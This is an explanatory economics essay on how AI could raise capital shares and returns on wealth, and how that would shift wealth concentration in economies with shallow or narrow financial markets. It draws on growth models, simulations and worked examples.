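# AI capital returns and wealth concentration where financial markets are shallow

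## The question and the arithmetic of wealth concentration

Household wealth is what a family owns, including land, houses, bank deposits and shares, minus what it owes. It is far more unequal than income nearly everywhere. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of the population holds well over half of all wealth in every region of the world, and the poorest half often owns next to nothing. The report estimates that the top tenth holds three quarters of wealth worldwide and the bottom half holds 2%.

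Artificial intelligence may push these figures further apart. A company that hands its customer service to a language model pays less in wages and more to whoever owns the model, the computers it runs on and the company's shares. In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, Milanovic (2026) expects a larger share of national income to go to capital, and the incomes of well-off people to rise because most shareholders are well-off. He adds that inequality need not rise if people at many income levels own capital.

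That condition is hard to meet in most developing economies, where few households own shares, many firms cannot borrow, and foreigners own much of the capital. Wealth does not necessarily concentrate faster there, even though few people can buy into the gains, because the same conditions can also shut out the local rich, and a good part of the profit may go to owners abroad.

Economists have mostly studied the links in this chain separately, asking how automation affects profits, who earns high returns, and how finance affects inequality. Nobody seems to have followed the whole chain through a poorer economy. The accounting that connects the links is simple and needs only a few terms.

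### The terms

AI capital means the data centres, chips, models, software and company equity that earn income from AI. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, stresses how physical the current boom is, since training and running models takes buildings, power supply, cooling, network equipment and specialised chips. A share in a data-centre company is a claim on the profits of its buildings and machines, so a total of the world's AI capital should count the machines or the shares, not both. The shares matter more for the distribution of wealth because they determine who collects the income.

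The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to owners of assets; the labour share is the rest. In the developed world the capital share has historically moved between 20% and 40%, as Trammell and Patel (2025) note in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality under full automation. The capital share equals the return on capital multiplied by the stock of capital, measured in years of national income. If a country's capital is worth four years of income and earns 6%, the capital share is 24%. It rises to 32% if the return rises to 8%, or to 30% if the return stays at 6% and the stock grows to five years of income. Milanovic expects AI to make production use more capital per worker while the rate of profit holds steady or rises, so the capital share could rise in either way.

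Only a higher return makes existing fortunes grow faster. The return on wealth is what a household's assets earn in a year, including capital gains, as a percentage of their value. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) measured it for Norway's taxpayers in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, using administrative records. They divided each year's income from an asset by its value at the start of the year and corrected for purchases and sales during the year. Between 2005 and 2015, net worth earned an average of 3.8% a year after inflation. Returns varied widely between households, which economists call return heterogeneity, and part of this variation was persistent, with some households doing better year after year.

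The average yearly return overstates how fast wealth grows when returns are volatile. An investment that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero, but its owner has lost a quarter of the money. Wealth grows at the log return, which is the compound rate. The log return falls further below the yearly average as volatility rises.

People often confuse two other terms that describe the financial system. The first, financial depth, is the size of credit and securities markets relative to the economy. The usual measure is bank lending to the private sector as a percentage of GDP. The World Bank's *Financial depth* page gives 103% for high-income countries, more than four times the average in low-income ones, and lists Angola, Cambodia and Yemen at under 10% from 1980 to 2010. Shares and private bonds together were worth 151% of GDP in developed economies in 2008–2010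 and 76% in developing ones.

Financial access is how many people and firms can use accounts, credit and investment products. *Financial Development in 205 Economies, 1960 to 2010* (Čihák, Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues, 2013) presents a database that scores depth, access, efficiency and stability separately, and concludes that deep systems do not necessarily give wide access. For example, a country can have huge banks that lend to only a few hundred conglomerates. *Finance and Wealth Inequality* (Hasan, Horvath and Mares, 2018) measures depth by combining bank credit, pension and mutual fund assets, insurance premiums and the size of the stock market, and measures access by bank branches and cash machines per 100,000 adults. Branches and cash machines are a weak proxy for the kind of access that matters with AI, such as being able to buy shares in a chip maker. According to *Introducing a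 New Broad-based Index of Financial Development* (Svirydzenka, 2016), a typical study of finance and inequality leaves access out altogether and uses credit or stock market value relative to GDP, both of which measure depth.

South Africa shows why it helps to distinguish a market's depth from access to it. The country ranks in the top quarter worldwide by bank credit, but it also has the highest income inequality on record, with a Gini coefficient of 0.63 in 2014, according to Trammell and Patel. (The Gini runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it.) So a developing economy can have a deep market without ordinary households sharing in its returns. A "shallow" market may have low depth, narrow access, or both.

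### Three comparisons

The claim that AI widens inequality can refer to three gaps, and a country may do well on one and badly on another.

The top wealth share measures wealth inequality within a country as the fraction of household wealth held by the richest group, often the richest tenth. India's richest tenth holds 65%, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary of the *World Inequality Report 2026*.

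A second gap separates residents from foreign owners. When a hospital in Nairobi pays a licence fee to a model developer in California, the profit goes to the developer's shareholders and is not counted in Kenya's top wealth share. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares the same automated economy under foreign and under resident owners of the AI. Licence income leaves the country under foreign ownership but stays under resident ownership, where inequality of household net worth ends up higher because the income goes to households in proportion to the equity they already hold. In the resident-ownership run, the top tenth's share rises while the top hundredth's hardly moves, so the gains enrich the owning class as a whole more than the very richest within it. That detail depends on how the simulation distributes profits, and would be different in a country where three families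 own the AI companies. The main result is more robust, but it is awkward because a country that loses the income to foreigners looks better on domestic inequality alone.

AI could also widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The average person in North America and Oceania has about €125 a day and the average person in Sub-Saharan Africa about €10, after the World Inequality Lab's adjustment for price differences. The Lab estimates that about 1% of world GDP flows each year from poorer to richer nations, roughly three times the volume of development aid, because poor countries pay a lot on their debts and earn little on what they hold abroad. Licence fees and dividends on AI would add to that flow. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to do more harm by ending the main way poor countries have caught up, which is to import equipment and know-how and put underused workers to work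 with them. International inequality could then grow even if the top share stayed flat inside every country.

A finding about one of these gaps is weak evidence about the others. The formula below covers the residents of one country, and foreign ownership affects it only by changing how much is left for residents to own.

### A formula for the top share

Call the wealth of the top group *T*, the wealth of everyone else *R*, and the top group's share of the total *s*. Then *s* is *T*/(*T* + *R*), the rest hold 1 − *s*, and dividing one share by the other gives

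*s*/(1 − *s*) = *T*/*R*

With a top share of 60%, the ratio is 1.5: the rich own a dollar and a half for every dollar that the others have. Taking natural logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, ln *T* − ln *R*, and the yearly change in the logarithm of a sum of money is its compound growth rate. So

yearly change in ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = growth rate of *T* − growth rate of *R*

This is an identity, so it holds whatever causes the growth, as long as the same households stay in each group. It is convenient because yearly gaps add up, which is not true for *s* itself, since a share already close to 100% has little room to rise.

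A group's wealth grows for two reasons. Its assets earn a return, which its members reinvest, and its members put aside part of their wages. AI acts on both. Suppose it raises the return on AI-exposed assets by some number of points. A group that keeps half its wealth in such assets gets half of that rise on its wealth as a whole, and a group that keeps a fiftieth of its wealth there gets a fiftieth. The fraction is the group's exposure share. AI therefore adds to the yearly change in ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))

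(exposure share of the top group − exposure share of the rest) × rise in the return

and then a second term for lost wages. If automation costs people their jobs or holds down their pay, they save less, and the growth of *R* slows by the lost saving as a percentage of *R*. The rich lose wages as well, but wages are small next to their wealth, so the effect on *T* is slight.

When every household has the same exposure share, the first term is zero and the top share does not change, however high the return. This is Milanovic's condition in algebra. But the formula describes only wealth, and income inequality can rise even when wealth inequality does not. Trammell and Patel consider a case where all Americans own the same mix of assets and the capital share rises to 100%. The Gini of income before redistribution would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the current Gini of wealth, although nobody's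 share of wealth had changed.

The identity can also be used to infer a gap in growth rates from a change in shares. The World Inequality Lab reports that the wealthiest 0.001% of humanity, fewer than 60,000 people, held almost 4% of the world's wealth in 1995 and over 6% in 2025. The log ratio of the top group's share to everyone else's rose by 0.43, from −3.18 to −2.75. Wealth at the very top therefore outgrew everyone else's by around 1.4 points a year, a small gap that produced a large shift because it lasted thirty years.

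Gomez (2024), in *Wealth Inequality and Asset Prices*, estimates exposure to stocks in general by relating a century of American wealth data to stock market returns. A 10% return on the market raises average wealth by 4.3%, the wealth of the top 1% by 5.4% and that of the top 0.01% by 7.8%. The share of the top 0.01% therefore grows by 3.5% of its own size, say from 10% of all wealth to 10.35%, and the exposure gap between that group and the rest is about 35 points. The gap depends heavily on how "the rich" are defined. For the top tenth, Gomez cites a much smaller effect, 0.25%, which implies an exposure gap of only about 10 points if the group holds three quarters of all wealth.

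AI assets may well be more concentrated than shares in general. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that ownership of AI will be more unequal than ownership of capital in general, because frontier models cost so much to train that a handful of companies dominate the world market. Capital, according to the same paper, is in turn distributed more unequally than human skill.

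Gomez also found that the effect of a good stock market year on top wealth shares hardly fades over the following years. In a model fitted to the American data, a one-off shock to the top 0.01%'s share takes about four decades to shrink to a third of its original size. An AI boom that lasted ten years and then stopped would affect the wealth distribution for a generation or more.

### Three invented economies

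The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. In each of three economies, the richest tenth starts with 60% of wealth. AI raises the return on exposed assets by 5 percentage points a year for ten years, owners reinvest everything, and wages don't change.

In the deep-market economy, the rich hold half their wealth in AI-exposed assets, and the rest hold a fifth of theirs, through pension funds and share accounts. The offshore economy has a shallow market, but its rich use brokers in London or New York to keep 40% of their wealth in exposed assets abroad, while hardly anyone else holds any. The landed economy also has a shallow market. Its rich own farmland, city plots and family firms and have a tenth of their wealth in exposed assets, while the rest have none.

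| Economy | Exposure share, top tenth | Exposure share, the rest | Added to ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) each year | Top share after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-market | 50% | 20% | 0.015 | 63.5% |
| Offshore | 40% | 2% | 0.019 | 64.5% |
| Landed | 10% | 0% | 0.005 | 61.2% |

For the deep-market economy, the gap of 30 points times the 5-point rise gives 0.015 a year, or 0.15 over the decade. Adding this to the starting value, ln(1.5) = 0.405, gives 0.555. That corresponds to a ratio of 1.74, and 1.74 divided by 2.74 is 63.5%.

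Both shallow economies have few small investors, yet wealth concentrates faster in the offshore economy than in the deep-market one, and much more slowly in the landed economy. Moving from the deep-market economy to the offshore one lowers ordinary households' exposure by 18 points and that of the rich by only 10, so the gap widens. Moving to the landed economy lowers ordinary households' exposure by 20 points and that of the rich by 40, so the gap narrows. Whether a shallow market speeds up or slows down concentration therefore depends on whom it keeps out and whether the rich have a way around it.

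The landed economy's top share stays low because almost nobody in the country owns the assets that are gaining, so the low share is not a sign of success. Over the decade, the extra return adds about 10% to the wealth of ordinary households in the deep-market economy, about 1% in the offshore economy and nothing in the landed one. If the landed economy's firms and hospitals buy AI services from abroad, the profit goes to foreigners, and the gap widens between residents and foreign owners.

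A 5-point rise is also large. If it applied to all net worth, it would more than double the 3.8% average return on Norwegian net worth. With a 1-point rise, the top share after ten years would be 60.7% in the deep-market economy, 60.9% offshore and 60.2% in the landed economy, and no household survey could detect these differences. The exposure gaps are also on the high side, at least for a whole tenth of the population, because 30 points is closer to the American gap for the top 0.01% than to the gap for the top tenth. The timing of the gains hardly matters. If investors expected the whole decade of gains and bid up prices in the first year, the rich would get their money sooner, but the top share after ten years would be the same.

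The advantage of wide access comes entirely from small savers letting their gains accumulate. If the rich reinvest all of their extra return and everyone else spends half of theirs, that advantage disappears: the deep-market economy ends at 64.7% and the offshore one at 64.6%. Families that need the dividends to live on get a higher income from owning shares, but their part of the nation's wealth still shrinks.

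Suppose ordinary households save an amount equal to 3% of their wealth each year out of their pay, and automation cuts this to 2%. The log ratio then rises by an additional 0.01 a year in all three economies. With full reinvestment, the top share reaches 65.8% in the deep-market economy, 66.7% offshore and 63.5% in the landed economy, which is the same share the deep-market economy reaches without any loss of wages. Wealth can therefore become more concentrated even in a country whose rich own no AI assets, because its workers save less. Many of the world's poor already save nothing, so lost wages would reduce their wealth when they sell land or livestock to get by.

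### Fortunes that rise and fall

The formula follows two fixed sets of households, whereas published top shares record what the richest tenth, or the richest 400 people, own each year, whoever they are. The membership of these groups changes a good deal. About a tenth of the Forbes 400, the magazine's list of the richest Americans, drops off every year, according to Zheng (2021). Gomez (2019) notes in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* that fewer than one in ten of the households on the 1983 list were still there in 2017.

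Turnover pushes the measured top share up, because anyone who enters the top group has, by definition, more wealth than the person they replace. Gomez splits the growth of the top share into a "within" term, which is how much faster the wealth of people already at the top grew than the economy, and a "displacement" term, which is the wealth of those who entered minus the wealth of those who left. Since 1983 the within term has added 1.9% a year to the share of the top 400, and displacement 2.3%. A later version, *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez, 2023), also treats deaths and population growth separately, and attributes half of the recent rise to entry and exit.

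The invented economies contain only the within term. What they leave out has a formula of its own, provided that individual fortunes scatter randomly around the average of the rich:

displacement per year = ½ (ζ − 1) ν²

Here ν (nu) is the yearly volatility of a single rich household's wealth, excluding movements common to all, and ζ (zeta) describes the shape of the distribution at the top, with lower values for more extreme inequality. Gomez measures ζ at about 1.5 and ν at about 27% for the Forbes 400, which gives displacement of a little under 2% a year, near the observed figure. Displacement shrinks as ζ falls, because a newcomer in a very unequal society needs a larger gain in wealth to reach the top. It fell from 3.2% a year in the 1980s to 1.5% in the 2010s, half because ζ fell and half because fortunes became less volatile.

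AI could raise ν. Gomez found that households entering the top had innovated more than those they displaced, and that displacement rises and falls with the pace of innovation in the economy. If AI created and destroyed fortunes quickly enough to raise ν from 27% to 35%, displacement would rise from about 1.8% to about 3.1% a year, even if what the old rich earn did not change.

The invented economies also leave out changes in saving, which is the other large omission. Blanchet (2023), in *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, uses American data since 1962 to separate the effects of mobility, saving, wages, returns, demography, inheritance and marriage between people of similar wealth. He ranks higher saving at the top first among the causes of the rise in the richest 1%'s share of wealth since the 1980s. Because the invented economies hold the saving habits of the rich constant,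 they isolate what AI adds but do not forecast where the top share would end up.

These omissions have opposing effects in the landed economy. A few founders with access to foreign capital could build AI businesses and become richer than the landowning families, and the measured top share would rise well above 61.2% even though the old rich had gained almost nothing. But founders need money to start, and where banks lend mainly against land, most people with ideas may never get it.

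## How automation raises the capital share and the return on wealth

The example of three invented economies assumed a 5-point rise in the return on AI-exposed assets. Such a rise may not last. A high return encourages people to save and firms to build more machines, and each extra machine then earns a little less. If the return falls all the way back to its old level, the country ends up with more capital because of automation, but owners earn the same percentage on it as before, and existing fortunes grow no faster. Economists disagree about how far the return falls, mainly because they disagree about how much more people save when it is higher.

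In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) built a model in which automation permanently raises the return on wealth. They fitted it to the United States between 1980 and 2014, when computers and robots took over routine work, but the mechanism applies to any technology that moves tasks from people to machines.

### Tasks, machines and savers

Each group of workers in the model has its own tasks, some of which machines can do. Automation lets machines do more of them. Firms use machines wherever possible because they are cheaper than workers, and in the US version of the model they are 30% cheaper. The model uses a Cobb–Douglas production function, so each task keeps a fixed share of total spending. The capital share, before depreciation, is therefore the share of spending that goes to tasks done by machines. If machines take over tasks worth 8% of output, the capital share rises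 by 8 percentage points.

Firms now want more capital. Measured in years of the national wage bill, the amount they want is

capital share ÷ (1 − capital share) × 1 ÷ (return + depreciation rate)

In 1980 the American capital share was 34.5%. With a return of 6.5% and depreciation of 5% a year, firms wanted capital worth about 4.6 years of wages. By 2014 the capital share had reached 42.8%. At the old return, firms would have wanted capital worth 6.5 years of wages, or 42% more.

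Someone has to save enough to fund the extra capital that automation uses. The textbook growth model treats the population as one immortal family, which keeps saving as long as the return on capital exceeds its discount rate, the minimum return it requires for putting off consumption. In this model the family funds all the extra capital, the return falls back to its starting level, and the whole productivity gain goes to wages.

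Moll and colleagues drop the assumption that families live forever. Each household in their model runs a constant risk of losing everything it owns and starting again from its wages. This "dissipation shock" represents the many ways fortunes end, such as an owner dying without caring about the heirs, a generation spending everything, or a business becoming obsolete. Because people have to keep rebuilding fortunes out of wages, a country can hold more capital relative to its wage bill only if the return is high enough to make them build wealth faster. The supply of capital therefore slopes upwards, so when automation raises demand for capital, both the amount of capital and its return rise.

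In the simplest US version of the model, the return on wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2% and stays there. Capital grows by 15% relative to output, but would have grown by 25% if the return had stayed the same. Output rises by 11%, yet average wages are 3% lower in 2020 and still about 1% lower in the long run. Wages fall because automation raises productivity by only 2.5%, and workers and owners must share this gain. Since capital starts with 34.5% of income, a 10% increase in what firms pay for it would take up 3.45% of output, more than the entire gain.

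### Why the capital share sets the tail

The long-run return follows a short formula:

return on wealth − discount rate = *p* × σ × net capital share

Here *p* is the yearly probability of a dissipation shock. Moll and colleagues set it at 4.5%, so a fortune lasts 22 years on average. Sigma (σ) measures how much people dislike consuming little now and a lot later. When the return exceeds the discount rate, a household lets its wealth grow each year by the difference divided by σ, or half the difference when σ is 2. The net capital share is capital's share of income after subtracting depreciation.

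The formula comes from balancing gains against losses. Count a household's wealth as its assets plus the present value of its future wages, and call the growth rate of this total μ (mu). In a steady state, what lucky households add each year must equal what unlucky ones lose:

μ × (assets + value of future wages) = *p* × assets

μ/*p* is the fraction of total wealth that consists of assets, which equals the net capital share. μ also equals the difference between the return and the discount rate, divided by σ, so the return is the discount rate plus *p* × σ × the net capital share. With American values, *p* × σ is 9%, so every 10 percentage points on the net capital share add 0.9 points to the return.

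The same ratio, μ/*p*, determines how rich the richest become. With *p* at 4.5%, about one household in a hundred goes a century without a shock, and its wealth compounds throughout. The luckiest 1% end up with at least 100^(μ/*p*) times their starting wealth. That is 2.9 times at a net capital share of 23%, roughly the American figure in 1980, and 4 times at 30%. For the luckiest household in ten thousand, the multiple rises from 8 to 16 over the same range. Statisticians call μ/*p* the tail index. It is the inverse of the ζ used above for the Forbes 400, so a higher value means a thicker tail, with the very richest holding more of total wealth.

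In the model of Moll and colleagues, most of the increase in the income share of the top 1% comes from ownership of capital becoming more concentrated, as fortunes that survive grow faster. A higher capital share also raises inequality because the rich own most of the capital, but Moll and colleagues find that this more familiar effect is small. Given who earned what in 1980, one more point on the net capital share raises the top 1%'s income share by only 0.07 points, whereas the actual share doubled from 10% to 20% between 1980 and 2012.

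### The American calibration

The simple version of the model produces far too little inequality. Its tail index equals the net capital share, about 0.2, whereas the index for American incomes is nearer 0.7. Moll and colleagues therefore add risk by letting only 6.6% of households own businesses, whose returns vary from owner to owner, while everyone else holds safe bonds. Business owners borrow from the bondholders and hold $1.30 of business capital for every dollar of their own wealth. Inequality then depends on the return gap, which is the return on the owners' wealth minus the discount rate and minus σ times the economy's growth rate.

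When Moll and colleagues put the rise in the capital share from 34.5% to 42.8% into their model, the return gap widens from 4 to 5.2 percentage points a year and the tail index of income rises from 0.54 to 0.65. With this kind of tail, the richest tenth of the top 1% would receive 45% of that group's income, up from 35%. Incomes rise by about 55% for the top 0.1% and fall by 5–10% below the median. The change in the tail index is about 75% of the measured US increase according to the paper's introduction, and roughly 70% according to its results section.

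The 75% figure depends on a large, openly stated assumption that automation caused the whole fall in the labour share. Greater market power for firms or lower taxes on capital would have had the same effect at the top of the distribution. The 75% is therefore what automation would explain if nothing else had changed the labour share.

The model's transition is also too slow. It compares two steady states, and moving from one to the other takes much longer than the three decades in which American top incomes rose sharply. Moll and colleagues suggest that lasting differences in returns between households would speed up the transition. Their model also leaves out changes in asset prices, which can make shareholders rich long before profits rise.

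Historical returns are consistent with the mechanism but don't prove it. The return on business capital rose, although safe interest rates fell by 3 percentage points between 1960 and 2020. The fall in safe rates seems to contradict the model, but the rich gain from low rates when they borrow to invest. Moll and colleagues estimate that since 1980 the return on the wealth of the top 1% has risen by 0.5 to 2 points, and the return gap by 1.5 to 3.5 points, partly because growth slowed.

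The return on investment does not rise in every model. In one scenario in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), productivity drives capital growth, and the return on investment falls as capital becomes more plentiful. Households earn even less than that return, because the costs of automating exceed the extra profits. Companies that overspend on AI could also end up with a lot of new equipment that earns little for its owners.

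### British households and AI

AI and earlier automation affect different workers. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an IMF working paper (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), compares the two using a survey of 28,588 British employees. Over 60% of workers in the top tenth of incomes have jobs that are highly exposed to AI, against fewer than 20% in the bottom tenth. Low earners are more exposed than high earners to routine automation. High earners also own most of the shares, so they stand to lose wages but gain capital income.

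Rockall and colleagues put these patterns into the Moll model, calibrated to the United Kingdom, and projected the effects to 2048. Nobody knows how much AI will raise the capital share, so they assumed a rise of 5.5 percentage points, the same as for automation between 1980 and 2014. They then varied how AI affects skilled workers and how firms decide to adopt it.

| Scenario | Capital share | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Average wage |
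|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine automation, 1980–2014 | +5.5 points | +2.05 points | +6.89 points | +0.2% |
| AI replaces exposed work | +5.5 points | −1.73 points | +7.18 points | +0.2% |
| AI also makes some workers more valuable | +5.5 points | −0.22 points | +7.16 points | +0.2% |
| Firms choose how much AI to adopt | +10.2 points | −3.91 points | +13.67 points | −0.5% |

In the main AI scenario, wages become more equal because AI takes over the work of well-paid people, but wealth becomes much less equal. If AI complements skilled workers, as it may well do in law or medicine, most of the fall in wage inequality disappears, while wealth inequality rises by almost as much. When firms can choose how much AI to use, they adopt far more of it, since replacing expensive workers saves more money. Rockall and colleagues also simulate a 15% capital tax in the version where firms can choose,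 and find that it lowers wealth inequality but reduces output substantially.

The wealth Gini rises by almost the same amount for AI as for routine automation. In all four rows, it rises about 1.3 points for each point increase in the capital share. The predicted rise in wealth inequality therefore depends much more on the assumed size of the shock, and on the assumption that only a tenth of households can invest in businesses, than on anything specific to AI. The wage results do depend on which jobs AI affects. They also assume that nobody changes occupation or becomes unemployed and that AI creates no new kinds of work.

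### When accumulation stops correcting itself

In the Moll model, the capital share rises because machines become able to do new tasks, and accumulating more of the same machines doesn't change it. Trammell and Patel focus on accumulation. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Workers with two hands have little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which held inequality down.

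The strength of this correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms swap workers for machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If capital per worker grows by 10% and the elasticity is 0.5, the return falls by about 20% relative to wages, so owners as a group earn less compared with workers even though they own more. If the elasticity is 2, the return falls by only about 5% relative to wages, and owners earn more compared with workers. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when the elasticity is above one and gross complements when it is below one. In the Moll model, the elasticity is exactly one.

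In a chapter on Piketty's book, Raval likewise points out that its central prediction, that slower growth raises the capital share, requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one. Carroll and Young (2018) compare economies with and without growth and find that rich households accumulate more when growth is zero. Inequality still tends to be lower without growth, because the extra capital raises wages relative to the return on capital. It is higher only if the elasticity is substantially above one.

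Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, published between 1961 and 2017, which puts the American elasticity of substitution between capital and labour firmly below one. They add that the capital share has been roughly constant for centuries and that inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. But all of these estimates come from a world in which machines needed people to run them. Once robots and AI can do every job, including building more robots, extra machines no longer need extra workers. The return on capital then stops falling as capital accumulates, and the capital share rises towards 100%. Any lasting difference in saving then makes incomes diverge without limit. A difference in returns would have the same effect, and rich investors may earn higher returns through access to private companies.

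In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but says they also assume, without stating it, that humans rather than AIs will keep owning the capital and that property rights will survive a complete transformation of the economy. If either assumption fails, the distribution of wealth among people matters much less than who is in control.

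### Albrecht's reply

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may make it easy to substitute capital for labor, but he disputes that a rising capital share must reach 100%. He draws a demand curve for capital, which slopes down because each extra machine adds less value, and a supply curve at the lowest return that savers accept. Accumulation stops where the curves cross. Easy substitution flattens the demand curve, so the curves cross at a larger amount of capital, with a capital share of perhaps 50%, 60% or 70%. The share reaches 100% only if the curves never cross, meaning that the return stays above the savers' minimum however much capital exists.

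Albrecht also argues that AI raises this minimum. Savers want perhaps 3–5% a year for waiting, plus compensation for the value their machines lose. A chip loses value quickly when next year's chip is much better, and he considers a loss of 30% a year plausible for the most advanced hardware. A machine would then have to earn about 33% of its price every year indefinitely.

The argument about obsolescence is weaker than it looks. Old chips lose value because a dollar buys more computing power each year, and this also raises what a new dollar of investment can earn. Suppose a dollar of hardware produces 20 cents of output a year and needs to produce 33. If performance per dollar improves by 30% a year and computing power stays equally useful, new hardware will pass 33 cents in two years. Albrecht's stronger point is that computing power may not stay equally useful, because customers may care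 little about the trillionth chip and land or energy may run short.

Another of Albrecht's assumptions matters more for the growth of fortunes. In his benchmark, as in the textbook model, savers supply any amount of capital at a fixed return. AI could then raise the capital share from 35% to 70% without changing the long-run return on wealth. Old fortunes would grow no faster than before, and inequality would depend on who saved to buy the new machines. Moll and colleagues get their result by rejecting this assumption. They consider their own version cautious because much of the evidence suggests that the supply of capital is less elastic than they assumed.

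Trammell and Patel allow that the labour share could even rise if AI is extremely productive but people remain indispensable for some goods and services. Suppose households spend $50 on things that AI can make and $50 on care from other people, and the price of the AI goods falls by 90%. If households only double the quantity of AI goods they buy, their spending on them drops to $10, and the $50 they spend on carers becomes 83% of the total. If they instead buy twenty times the original quantity, spending on AI goods rises to $100 and the carers' share falls to a third. So the capital share depends on how much more people buy when prices fall, as well as on what machines can do.

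### A small economy at the world interest rate

These arguments all treat the economy as closed, with residents' savings paying for its machines. But a developing country can borrow abroad or let foreign companies build there. If foreigners invest freely at a fixed world return, the local return can't rise, because any increase attracts foreign money until the increase disappears. AI then changes the amount of capital but not the return on it. Moll and colleagues show that when the cost of capital doesn't change, the whole productivity gain goes to wages. With their US numbers, a 2.5% productivity gain would raise average wages by 3.8%, whereas wages fall in their closed economy. Applying this result to a small open economy is an inference, since all their published model runs are for a closed one.

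The inference rests on two weak assumptions. The first is that owners of AI earn only a normal return, with no monopoly profit. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, licence fees for foreign AI take about an eighth of output, and foreigners come to own around 70% of the country's capital. If the AI companies' pricing power grows with automation, the fees reach a quarter of output or more and foreigners end up with nearly all of the capital. The second assumption is that the world return is fixed, but automation in the large economies helps to set it. In a recomputation of the American calibration, the safe interest rate rises from 4.9% to 5.2%. A country whose foreign debt equals half its GDP would then pay an extra 0.15% of GDP a year, whether or not it used any AI.

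Most countries are somewhere between closed and fully open. Kleinman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neoclassical Growth in an Interdependent World*, model many countries and find that barriers to trade and to capital flows jointly determine each economy's steady state. *Capital Flows and Income Inequality* (2023) models a small economy where entrepreneurs borrow from local banks and from foreigners, who charge a risk premium. In a similar model, *Capital Controls and Income Inequality*, the foreign interest rate determines what ordinary savers earn on deposits. When the government cuts its tax on capital inflows, loans become cheaper and the entrepreneurs' return falls, but the deposit rate does not change, so inequality declines in the long run. The short-run effects differ because a surge of cheap foreign money also raises the value of existing capital.

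Neither of these two models includes automation, so AI's effect on such an economy has to be worked out. A useful middle case is a country that trades bonds with the rest of the world but whose businesses belong to local investors. The *Supplement to "Uneven Growth"* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) contains almost all the equations for this case, and it adds a borrowing limit under which lenders accept only part of a business as collateral. The table below shows the solutions with the American parameters and the same rise in the capital share, from 34.5% to 42.8%. The top row reproduces the published result, and the other two are new calculations that hold the bond rate at 4.9%.

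| Economy | Return on business capital | Investors' return gap | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 6.5% → 7.0% | 4.0 → 5.2 points | 0.54 → 0.65 |
| World bond rate | 6.5% → 6.7% | 4.0 → 4.9 points | 0.54 → 0.63 |
| World bond rate, businesses worthless as collateral | 8.1% → 9.1% | 4.7 → 5.7 points | 0.57 → 0.67 |

Access to world credit removes less than a fifth of the increase in the tail index. The return on business capital barely rises, but local investors borrow more at the low foreign rate and so earn more on their own money. By the end, foreign lenders finance about a sixth of the country's capital. Opening the bond market therefore does little to limit wealth concentration as long as a small group of residents owns all the businesses. Only foreign owners, or many more local ones, would compete the return away.

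### Weak finance

In the last row of the table, investors can borrow against their future wages but not against their businesses. Firms are short of capital, and the return on it is much higher even before AI arrives. Automation then raises that return by one percentage point, compared with 0.2 points when credit is easy. Yet ordinary savers can't buy into the firms, so they lend abroad at 4.9%. At the end, the country's net lending to foreigners equals about a fifth of its capital stock, while its businesses earn 9.1%.

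The effect on concentration is smaller. Automation raises the tail index by 0.10 with the borrowing limit and by 0.09 without it, so weak credit makes the country more unequal to begin with but adds little to the increase from automation. The calculation uses American parameters, and in a developing economy the share of households that own businesses, the risks they run and the starting capital share would all be different. It also assumes that everyone in the investing group is equally able to borrow, which is far from true in most places.

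Weak finance can also mean that families have no insurance and no safe place for their savings, so an illness or a bad harvest wipes out their wealth. The simple model represents this as a higher *p*. If *p* doubled to 9%, each 10 points on the net capital share would add 1.8 points to the return instead of 0.9. The supply of capital would be less elastic, output would grow less, and average wages would be more likely to fall. The tail of the wealth distribution would hardly thicken, because fortunes would grow twice as fast but also disappear twice as often, and the tail index would stay close to the net capital share. A high return on wealth in a poor country therefore does not prove that its fortunes are growing into dynasties.

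Expensive capital also slows automation. In the version of the British model where firms choose whether to automate, they use a machine only when it costs less than the worker. Rockall and colleagues note that firms in countries with cheap labour or poor infrastructure may keep people in jobs that machines could do. Before AI arrives, firms in the last row of the table pay 13.1% a year for capital, including depreciation, against 11.5% in the closed economy. Some tasks worth automating at 11.5% are not worth automating at 13.1%, so the capital share would rise by less than the 8 points the table assumes.

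## How much capital income AI would create in poorer economies

The 8-point rise in the capital share is a figure for the United States and is probably too large for most developing economies. A smaller proportion of people there do the office work that AI can take over, and many have no employer who could replace them. AI would therefore create less capital income in these economies, but that income might go to fewer people. The capital share itself is hard to measure in poor countries.

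### Measuring the shares when people work for themselves

Statisticians record employees' pay as labour income and company profits as capital income. A self-employed tailor earns money from both her work and her sewing machine, and because the two can't be separated exactly, statisticians record the total as mixed income. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed, and almost 90% work in businesses with fewer than ten people. Counting only employees' pay as labour income therefore makes workers' share of income in these countries look far too small and owners' share far too large.

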